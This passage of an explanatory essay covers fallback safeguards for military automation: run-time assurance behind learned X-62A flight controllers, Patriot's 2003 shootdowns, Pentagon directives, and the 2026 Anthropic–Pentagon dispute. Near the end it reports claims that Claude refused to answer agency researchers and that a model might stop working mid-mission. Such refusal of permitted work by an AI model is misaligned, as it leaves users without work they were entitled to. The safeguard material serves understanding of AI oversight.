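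If the attackers reach the target's computers through the network they are disabling, they may also be unable to send the command that restores it. They could build in an expiry time, like a mine's, but the Gulf War is a reason not to trust one that has worked only in tests. An opponent who finds the intrusion will probably close the way in, so attackers who cancel the operation by mistake can't simply repeat it. And if the network also carries warnings of nuclear attack, the opponent may treat its failure as the start of one.

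### The price of moving early

Moving early can keep a check from adding any delay. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach a target and a check takes 15, doing one after the other takes 55 minutes, but doing both at once takes 40. In general, the total time falls from the sum of the two times to the longer of them.

The time saved depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a model recommends 100 targets a day, an aircraft sets off for each, and reviewers reject 40, which would be consistent with Maven's reported accuracy. The other 60 strikes each happen 15 minutes sooner, saving 15 hours in total. The aircraft sent toward the 40 rejected targets each fly out for 15 minutes and back for 15, wasting 20 flying hours in total. With 10 rejections, the time saved rises to 22.5 hours and the wasted flying falls to five.

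Those flying hours matter most when aircraft are scarce, as they probably were in the Iran campaign. An aircraft on its way to a false target isn't available for a real one. The flight also burns fuel, puts wear on the aircraft and may bring it within range of air defences. An enemy who learns that the model moves aircraft by itself could put out decoys to exhaust the crews or draw them into an ambush.

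Moving early puts pressure on the reviewers too. A lawyer who has doubts about a target will find it harder to ask for another hour when an aircraft is overhead with 20 minutes of fuel left. The review then has a deadline unrelated to the evidence. One remedy is to have the crew return automatically when the fuel reaches a set level, without anyone having to explain why there was no strike.

Finally, the enemy may attack the radio link that carries the later order. Jamming prevents some strikes if crews need a "go" code to attack, but if they attack unless recalled, it makes them carry out strikes their commanders have cancelled. Flights that begin on a model's recommendation should need the code, because so many of them will begin by mistake. Commanders will reasonably object that an enemy with a good jammer could then stop every attack. Strategic Air Command, facing the same problem, kept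 a general in the air in a jet equipped with radios, in case bombs destroyed its communications centres on the ground. A back-up link of this kind is expensive, but without one, commanders would have a strong reason to let crews attack unless told to stop.

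## The X-62A fighter: a verified controller behind a learned one

A back-up radio link is useful only if someone has time to use it. A fighter diving towards the ground may be seconds from impact, too late for any commander to call it off. If a learned controller (software trained by trial and error in a simulator) is flying, the aircraft needs an onboard safeguard that works without human input. Engineers can provide one kind of fallback mode by adding a second, much simpler controller that takes over from the learned one automatically.

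### The Simplex design

Crenshaw (2008) traces the design, called Simplex, to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. An advanced controller flies the aircraft. It may be a neural network that performs very well but that nobody can prove safe. A baseline controller backs it up. This second controller may only level the wings and pull up, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify that it meets its safety requirements. A monitor repeatedly predicts whether the baseline controller could still save the aircraft, and switches to that controller before it is too late. Engineers call the general method run-time assurance because the checking happens during the flight.

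The switch depends on the recoverable region, which is the set of all states (combinations of height, speed, direction and so on) from which the baseline controller can keep the aircraft within its limits. An aircraft can be within its limits now and still be outside the recoverable region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

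*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states the switching rule as a formula. Let *a* be the advanced controller's command, *b* the baseline controller's command and *R* the recoverable region. Let *x*′ be the state that the aircraft would reach by the next check if it followed *a*. The command *u* that reaches the aircraft is then

*u* = *a* if *x*′ is in *R*, and *u* = *b* otherwise.

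Suppose an aircraft is descending at 150 metres a second, the baseline controller needs 500 metres to recover, and the monitor checks the height every 0.1 seconds. The aircraft falls 15 metres between checks. At 520 metres the monitor can leave the advanced controller in charge, because the aircraft will still be at 505 metres at the next check. At 510 metres it has to switch to the baseline controller, because the next check, at 495 metres, would be too late. The switching height must therefore be at least 500 + 150 × 0.1 = 515 metres. Engineers then add a margin for errors in the measured height, gusts of wind and any delay before the controls respond.

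The 500 metres also changes with speed. An aircraft pulling out of a dive follows roughly an arc of a circle, and the height it loses is about

*v*²(1 − cos *γ*)/*p*,

where *v* is its speed, *γ* the angle of the dive and *p* the acceleration of the pull-up. At twice the speed and the same angle, the aircraft loses four times as much height. It then needs 2,000 metres to recover and falls 30 metres between checks, so the switching height rises from 515 to 2,030 metres. A monitor with one fixed height would act too late in fast dives or needlessly early in slow ones.

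### Pulling up for an unconscious pilot

The US Air Force already relies on run-time assurance to protect human pilots. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a student who blacked out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

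The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. The saves are good evidence that the system works, but confirming the 98% would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

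Fighter pilots sometimes fly low on purpose. If the system mistakes this for danger and makes a needless recovery, which engineers call a nuisance activation, the sudden climb could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Pilots who expected this would want to turn the system off. The obvious remedy is for the system to act late, as Auto GCAS did in 2016, when it recovered the aircraft after a spoken altitude warning and the instructor's first calls. Pilots can also override the system, according to Defence Blog, but counts of saves don't show how often they have needed to.

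Letting a pilot override the safeguard makes sense when the pilot is awake and can see the ground. Only a person should be able to use the override, because the safeguard exists for when the learned controller is wrong.

### Learned controllers in flight

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains its safeguards. The aircraft's simulation system confines each experiment to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which leaves room to recover. If a test crosses one of the system's limits, a "safety trip" turns off the experimental controller and restores normal F-16 handling. A safety pilot on board can also take control at any time. The X-62A differs a little from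 textbook Simplex because a person flies the recovery after a safety trip.

Learned controllers flew the X-62A 12 times from 1 to 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Some fought a simulated enemy at long range. Others came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and fought simulated opponents at close range. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that ACE made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, by which time the X-62A was flying against a real aircraft.

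Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the Air Force's account of the 21 flights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. In the dogfights against crewed F-16s, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed and they had been on a collision course, the safety pilot would have had just over a second to act.

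Kohler says that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it leaves out the other flights and how often the automatic trips acted. With only 21 flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence, even if no pilot had intervened on any of them. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues note that proving an autonomous controller safe by traditional testing may take hundreds of billions of hours, which is the main reason to put a safeguard behind it.

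The flights continued in 2024 (DARPA, *ACE*). That May, a learned controller flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In April 2026 the X-62A moved on to live sensor data, in tests that the Air Force and Lockheed Martin made public in August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). An infrared sensor tracked a T-38 jet, and a learned controller used its data to fly 27 intercepts in eight flights (Lockheed Martin, 2026, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*). Lockheed Martin made both the controller and the sensor, and it doesn't say how many attempts failed.

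### Blending instead of switching

A sudden change of controller can ruin a manoeuvre that was only slightly too ambitious. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A that mixes the two commands:

*u* = (1 − *λ*)*a* + *λb*, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*).

Here *h* measures how far inside the recoverable region the aircraft is, and *β* sets how late the backup begins to act. For example, if *β* is 0.01 per metre, the backup has less than 1% of the control at 500 metres from the edge, 37% at 100 metres and all of it at the edge.

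Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the system's limits in 14 tests. He tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet, dive through a floor of 18,700 feet and cross a geofence, a boundary set in software. The system kept the aircraft inside all three. It also limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load exceeded those limits by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than in the system's model. A proof of safety applies to the modeled aircraft, so engineers still have to allow for how the real one differs.

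Near the floor, the system also acted earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the pilot kept pushing. A stronger backup would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control. Singletary heads a company that sells such safety software, so independent tests would be useful.

In these flights, the safeguard supervised a person. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had put a related safeguard behind a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The April 2026 flights came closer to testing this in the air. They included a learned controller from another supplier and safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* doesn't report how often those rules were triggered.

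### Why a target has no switching height

Height, speed and separation from another aircraft are all measurable, and pulling up or turning away is usually safe. AI advice about targets is harder to check because no instrument measures whether a building is a lawful target. That depends on how people use the building and on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the earlier example, a model mistook a clinic for a command post. A monitor that could reliably tell the two apart would itself be a better targeting model, and engineers would have to verify it too.

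The error also comes without warning. A diving aircraft passes 600 metres before it reaches 515, so the monitor can switch in time, but the label "command post" is wrong from the moment the model produces it. A designer could use the model's confidence in place of height and hold back any target with a low score. That would catch some errors, but the vehicles and aerial that led to the wrong label would probably have raised the model's confidence as well.

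Designers must also decide what the system should do when it stops following the advice. Holding fire is usually safe when the target is a building, but it may be fatal for a ship facing an incoming missile, or for a patrol that needs a strike to escape an ambush. Changing modes can even fire the weapon, as happened with a Patriot battery in 2003.

Handing over to a person is safe only if that person is ready. The X-62A's safety pilot watches one controller throughout the flight and has separate means to take over. An officer who receives a doubtful target from a queue of thousands has not been watching that target, and may have only the model's summary to judge it by.

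### Limits that a monitor can check

Some military functions do have limits that software can measure. The table lists five, with a possible fallback for each.

| Limit | What the monitor measures | Possible fallback | What can still go wrong inside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic area | Position, speed and direction | Turn back | A strike on the wrong building |
| Time window | The time | Release no more weapons | Civilians arrive before the window closes |
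| Ammunition count | Weapons released so far | Wait for a new approval | Every permitted weapon hits the wrong target |
| Distance from friendly troops | Reported positions | Break off the attack | A unit has not reported where it is |
| Fuel | Fuel left and distance to base | Fly home | The aircraft leaves while troops still need it |

A geographic limit works much like the minimum height. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary needs room to turn, and the radius of a level turn is

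*v*²/(*g* tan *φ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the angle of bank. At 200 metres a second and a 60-degree bank, that is about 2,350 metres, so the turn must begin at least that far from the boundary. The time it takes to roll into the turn adds to the distance.

A monitor can also check whether an order leaves enough in reserve for the rest of a mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this idea to cars by testing whether a high-level command would still let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

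The same test would work for an aircraft's fuel. Suppose an aircraft is 200 kilometres from base, flies at 800 kilometres an hour, and must land with ten minutes of fuel in reserve. The flight home takes 15 minutes, so if it has 35 minutes of fuel, it has ten minutes to spare. A model then proposes searching an area 100 kilometres further out. The aircraft would arrive there with 27.5 minutes of fuel but would need 32.5 to return with its reserve. The monitor should block the order before the aircraft sets off, even though the aircraft still has more than enough fuel to get home from where it is.

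An ammunition limit caps the damage from a fault, though it can't make any single strike correct. If a system may release four weapons before a person has to renew its authority, a corrupted database can cause at most four wrong releases before someone can notice. The typed actions described earlier could enforce part of this limit by checking each request, but a run-time monitor also has to keep a running total so that a series of permitted requests doesn't add up to something nobody approved.

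An enemy can corrupt the measurements too. If jamming or false satellite signals shift an aircraft's apparent position by five kilometres, the monitor will enforce a boundary in the wrong place. The advanced controller and the monitor should therefore use different navigation sensors where possible. When those sensors disagree, the fallback has to rely on something that still works, such as a compass heading towards home.

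### A safeguard that saves time

Run-time assurance can speed up the adoption of AI, whereas most of the safeguards in earlier sections slow something down. The recoverable region depends on the aircraft and the baseline controller, not the learned one. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't need to repeat the safety verification each time they change the learned controller. They would need to if they hung heavier weapons under the wings, since a heavier aircraft needs more height to recover.

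The X-62A flights suggest that safety trips let engineers change controllers quickly. In December 2022, engineers switched between the two programmes' controllers in minutes. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the team could update a controller with data from one flight and fly it again within hours, and gave the safety trips much of the credit. DARPA's programme manager said that the aircraft's recent upgrade had brought full-scale testing forward by at least a year. These estimates come from people who ran the programmes, and the upgrade included more than safety trips. Still, the engineers could not have rewritten flight-critical software that quickly if they had needed to fully recertify the aircraft for each version.

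The saving comes only after a large initial effort. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes a follow-on programme that is fitting more F-16s for learned controllers. Months of ground testing and simulations dating back to 2024 preceded those aircraft's first flights in June 2026. A learned controller took over in July, again with a pilot on board to monitor it.

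A fixed safeguard also guarantees only the limits it checks. A new controller could stay above the minimum height on every flight and still lose every dogfight. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the learned controller.

For AI targeting, this means a military could replace a model within the Pentagon's 30 days without rebuilding the checks on area, time and ammunition. It would still have to test how well the new model identifies targets, because no verified controller checks that judgment. To be 95% sure that the model mislabels fewer than 2% of buildings, testers need it to get 149 known cases right in a row. They can prepare the cases in advance and run the test in an afternoon, but the cases must resemble the war the model will be used in, and the supplier must never have seen them.

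## Patriot in 2003: when a change of mode fires the weapon

Engineers designed and tested the X-62A's safety trip before anyone relied on it. US commanders had to improvise a fallback mode during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, after a battery of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, shot down a British jet. They wanted to prevent another mistake, but according to an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, the fallback helped to cause the next one.

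### Two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains how they work together. The radar detects and identifies targets, and a computer in the control station manages the launch. The missile flies towards a calculated intercept point, receives corrections by radio on the way, and uses its own radar to track the target at the end. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

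In both modes, the software classifies each object the radar detects. The battery fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Patriot followed rules that engineers wrote in advance, not a learned model. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the rules for automatic mode to Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the radar picture is more cluttered and targets are easier to misidentify. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, found in early studies that the rules were "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

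The Army changed its mind during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was firing Scud ballistic missiles, and an interception involves too many steps in too little time for people to direct each one, so crews switched to automatic mode. Some reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came to trust the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 arguing for more caution, but by his account it had no effect.

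### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003 (24 March in some accounts), a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. The jet became a valid target because the Patriot's software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

Identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that lets aircraft identify themselves to friendly radars, should have caught the error. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises before the war. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not correct this fault or cover it in operators' training.

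Hawley blames the habit of using automatic mode for both fatal shootdowns. Paul Scharre's 2016 report for CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, says instead that in this one the battery was in a mode that required human approval, and that the operator accepted the software's label. British investigators found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, which fits Scharre's version somewhat better.

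If Scharre is right, human approval did not help, because the crew had so little information. An aircraft that sends no IFF reply may be hostile, or its equipment may have failed. To tell which, a crew needs outside information, such as a flight plan or another unit's radar track, and needs it within a minute.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Ding writes in *Machine Failing* that pilots were afraid to fly in airspace covered by Patriot because its radars locked on to them so often.

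### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, but they also needed automatic mode in case Iraq fired ballistic missiles. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then track targets in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. Hawley says that the tactical director at the battalion headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18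 and killed the pilot.

A simplified rule for a launch in automatic mode shows what happened:

*launch* = *A* ∧ *T* ∧ *R* ∧ ¬*H*.

*A* means that automatic mode is on, *T* that the software has a track it classes as a valid target, *R* that a launcher is ready, and *H* that an operator has put a hold on the engagement. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". *R* was false while the launchers were on standby. According to Hawley, *A* and *T* were already true when the order came and nobody had set *H*, so making *R* true met the rule's last condition.

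| Mode | Launchers | What happens when a missile track appears |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system waits for an operator's approval |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch until someone makes a launcher ready |
| Automatic | Ready | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, because the battery would still have waited for approval. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

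Hawley had good access, because he led the Army's work on operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. But he wrote more than a decade later, in what he calls a mostly personal story, and the detail about the launchers comes only from him. AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* instead reports that an operator fired two missiles at the F/A-18 after the system misidentified it. That entry also wrongly describes Patriot as a Navy system, so Hawley is probably more reliable. If he is right, because of a precaution, the missiles fired when the order was only to get ready.

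An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley argues that this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Three explanations

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over a battery's functions. This would help a crew that has information the software lacks. It would have done less to protect the Tornado because, on Scharre's account, an operator already had to approve that launch.

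Hawley puts more weight on preparation. He says the Army trusted the system naively and did not train crews to supervise it. Supervising automation differs from controlling a weapon by hand because the operator watches for long periods and must then act almost at once. The Army general who asked for help with the problem described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

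Ding looks for earlier causes in how the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, developed it in a fixed sequence, with soldiers giving their views near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. Hawley told him that an early version of the controls was so sensitive that an insect landing on them could change the settings, and that the Army fielded that version anyway. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time and poor information. He makes a similar argument about the USS Vincennes, the US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

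Ding's explanation is strongest for the Tornado, because testing had revealed the danger years earlier. He concedes that the false track in the F/A-18 case was much harder to foresee. Better purchasing probably would not have prevented the confusion over the launchers either, since commanders invented the launcher procedure during the war, but a warning printed next to the switch might have helped more.

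After 2003 the military upgraded the software and adjusted the controls and displays. Ding thinks these changes did not fix the main problem, because the Army kept acquiring such systems in much the same way.

### Entering and leaving a fallback mode

A fallback mode has to be safe to enter, and the F/A-18 case suggests that it must also be safe to leave. In that case, it was safe to put the launchers on standby, but the danger came when someone took them off it.

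Designers can check for this before a war. The simplified launch rule has four true-or-false conditions, which give 2⁴ = 16 possible states, and only one of them produces a launch. Any one of four changes can move a battery into that state: a valid target appears, a launcher becomes ready, someone switches to automatic, or someone lifts a hold. Automatic mode is meant to respond to the first. People make the other three changes using the controls, and a tired officer might make any of them without meaning to fire.

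One solution is for the software to treat every track already on the screen as unapproved whenever someone changes a setting. The crew would have to authorise a launch against those tracks, while new ones could still get an automatic response. If a real missile is already on its way, waiting for approval would delay the launch by seconds.

An AI targeting queue could have the same fault. Suppose a headquarters approves 40 strikes an hour, suspects a software problem, and freezes the queue. After two hours of investigation, 80 approved strikes have built up. If lifting the freeze releases them all, an order that seems only to resume normal work would launch 80 strikes, some on targets that have since changed. Approvals should therefore lapse when the queue freezes. Approving the strikes again would take 80 person-minutes at one minute each.

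### Knowing which mode is on

People also have to know which mode the system is in, even if they are in another building. The battalion's tactical director gave an order whose effect depended on a setting at the batteries. The crews there could have told him the effect with a readback like the one artillery units use: "Launchers to ready in automatic. We will fire on the current track." That takes a few seconds, and he could then have cancelled the order.

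In August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to Ding, the captain had switched the navigation system to backup mode about an hour earlier. In that mode, crew at different stations could take over the steering, and they lost track of which station controlled which propeller.

The McCain's captain had come to use the backup mode routinely, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. The backup mode lacked some of the normal mode's built-in safeguards. Crews who rehearse a fallback also need to practise returning to the normal mode, or they may stay in the fallback.

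The Patriot crews had at most ten days, during a war, to get used to the standby arrangement, but a rehearsal can be quick. When flight-planning software had problems during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, Air Force programmers fixed it within 12 hours, testing each change on a separate copy first. A Patriot battalion could have spent half an hour simulating a missile track and giving each of its new orders in turn. The order to make launchers ready would then have fired a simulated missile.

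### A fallback that shares the fault

A fallback must also work without the part that failed. Scharre describes how the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan lost its backup power in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the backup generators started as planned. The earthquake also caused a tsunami, which then came over the flood walls and stopped 12 of the 13 generators. The generators could run without the grid, but a single event could disable both.

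Patriot's standby arrangement had a similar weakness. It gave a person time to look again, but the false track came from the radars, and the person had only data from those same radars to check it against. An infrared satellite, or a radar too far away to be affected by the same interference, would have been a real second source.

The same applies when staff switch off an AI model they no longer trust. If they go back to working by hand from a database that the model has been updating for months, they may work more slowly without getting rid of its errors. To avoid this, they would need a copy of the database from before the fault, or the original images and reports.

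Scharre adds that people tend to make different mistakes, while weapons with the same software can all fail in the same way at once. A fault in a Patriot update could affect every battery that installed it. Keeping some batteries on the previous version would limit the damage, but their crews might miss a threat that the update was meant to handle.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's rules for weapons like these are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the directive aims to reduce the likelihood and effects of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It lists human error, failures between people and machines, and degraded communications among the causes. By Hawley's account, the first two caused the F/A-18 shootdown.

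Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out the directive's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it, and an operator-supervised one can do so while a person watches and is able to step in. By these definitions, a Patriot battery changes category when someone switches its mode. Reviewers who examined each mode separately could approve both and still miss the danger of switching between them.

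The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its rule against choosing new targets after a communications link fails suits a drone far from its operator, but a Patriot crew sits in the battery's control station and can stop a launch without any link to headquarters. When the link fails, the crew loses outside information just when it may have a minute to decide. An order to hold fire whenever the link failed would protect friendly aircraft, but it would also let an enemy stop the battery from firing by cutting the link.

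A January 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and called for yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed no later than September, but by early December there was no public sign of the update. The Pentagon may have finished it quietly, as it did with a revision of its targeting doctrine in April, but any changes are unknown.

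According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is essentially how Patriot's automatic mode works. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but this describes current practice and doesn't contradict the doctrine's forecast.

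Just Security points out that the directive concentrates on the weapon, while AI increasingly advises on or automates the steps around it. Suppose staff change one setting so that a model's suggestions go straight to a strike cell instead of to a reviewer. The weapon is the same and still needs an operator to select its target, but one check is gone. An updated directive could require reviews of such changes as well as of weapons.

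The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* argues that better definitions won't be enough and that human control has to be hard-coded. Patriot is a reason to be careful about how that control is designed. In April 2003 the batteries could not fire until a person acted, which is a kind of hard-coded human control, but the person who acted did not know that his order would fire a missile.

### The people under the missile

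Keeping Patriot in semi-automatic mode might have saved the F/A-18 pilot, but it could have led to deaths on the ground. If a radar first detects a ballistic missile 100 kilometres away, travelling at 2,000 metres a second, the missile will land in 50 seconds. That is less than the minute the crew in the Tornado case had to decide, and the interceptor needs part of it to reach the missile.

A single missed missile can kill many people. In February 1991 a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers, more than a third of all the US troops killed in that war. Patriot failed to intercept it because of a timing error in the software, not because the crew were too slow. The error grew the longer the computer ran without a restart, and engineers had already written a correction.

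The two shootdowns of 2003 killed three people. Hawley counts them among 11 engagements, which leaves nine against real missiles. Suppose a slower mode would have prevented both shootdowns but let through a share *r* of the nine missiles, each of which would have killed *N* people on average. It would have saved lives overall only if

9 × *r* × *N* < 3,

which means that *r* × *N* has to be less than one third. If each missile would have killed 28 people, as at Dhahran, the slower mode could let through barely 1% of them. If most would have landed in open desert and *N* was 1, it could let through a third. The sum is rough, with only 11 engagements behind it, and it leaves out the lost aircraft and the pilots' fear of their own air defences. But it explains why commanders wanted to keep automatic mode even after the Tornado.

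Confining automatic fire to ballistic missiles did not protect the F/A-18. As far as Hawley's account shows, the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only. The false track looked like one. The restriction would still protect an aircraft that the software mistakes for an anti-radiation missile.

Commanders could instead leave automatic mode off and switch it on for a few minutes only when a satellite or a distant radar reports a launch. If a false track appeared when no launch had been reported, the system would need a person's approval to fire. But if the satellite missed a launch or the link was down, the crew would have to handle a real missile by hand, perhaps with less than a minute left. Switching to automatic could also fire a missile at a track already on the screen, so the software would have to treat such tracks as unapproved unless they matched the reported launch.

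## Claude and the Pentagon: working on when a model is withdrawn

In 2026, just before the war with Iran, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude because the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on what the military would be allowed to do with it. The Pentagon needed a fallback even though the model still worked, unlike the Patriot crews, who needed one because their software had made a mistake.

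### How the Pentagon came to depend on one model

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. A defence official said in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) that this was because Claude was the easiest model to run on Amazon's cloud, which makes up the largest part of the Pentagon's own. Google, OpenAI and xAI also won $200 million contracts in July 2025, but seven months later Claude was still the only leading model on the classified networks.

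The dependence therefore seems to have grown out of convenience. The Pentagon didn't know how dependent it was, and was reportedly asking commands how much they used Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the discovery "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

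Trump's order came on 27 February, the day before the first strikes on Iran. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March his chief information officer ordered it removed within 180 days.

### What each side feared

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance and said it asked only that all lawful uses be allowed. Michael objected that a supplier's limits make a model unpredictable. He imagined a mission during which the model detects what its operators are doing and "it stops working". According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC in November that Anthropic also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Amodei, however, said in February that he insisted on only two limits.

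Amodei argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that some uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He pointed out that the Pentagon had threatened both to ban Claude as a security risk and to commandeer it as essential to national security. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the two limits didn't affect any current operation (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

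Michael and Anthropic both worried that a model would be unpredictable. Michael feared it would refuse when people needed it, while Anthropic feared it would act when nobody was supervising it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have split over them. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under that law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public stance (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

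The other law covers the risk that "any person" might do so. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The majority held that the risk needn't involve malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges in the majority cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

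By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version of Claude it had already delivered. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. On this reasoning, the danger came more from training, which every supplier does, than from any remote switch.

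Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not yet decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

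### Minutes to swap, months to replace

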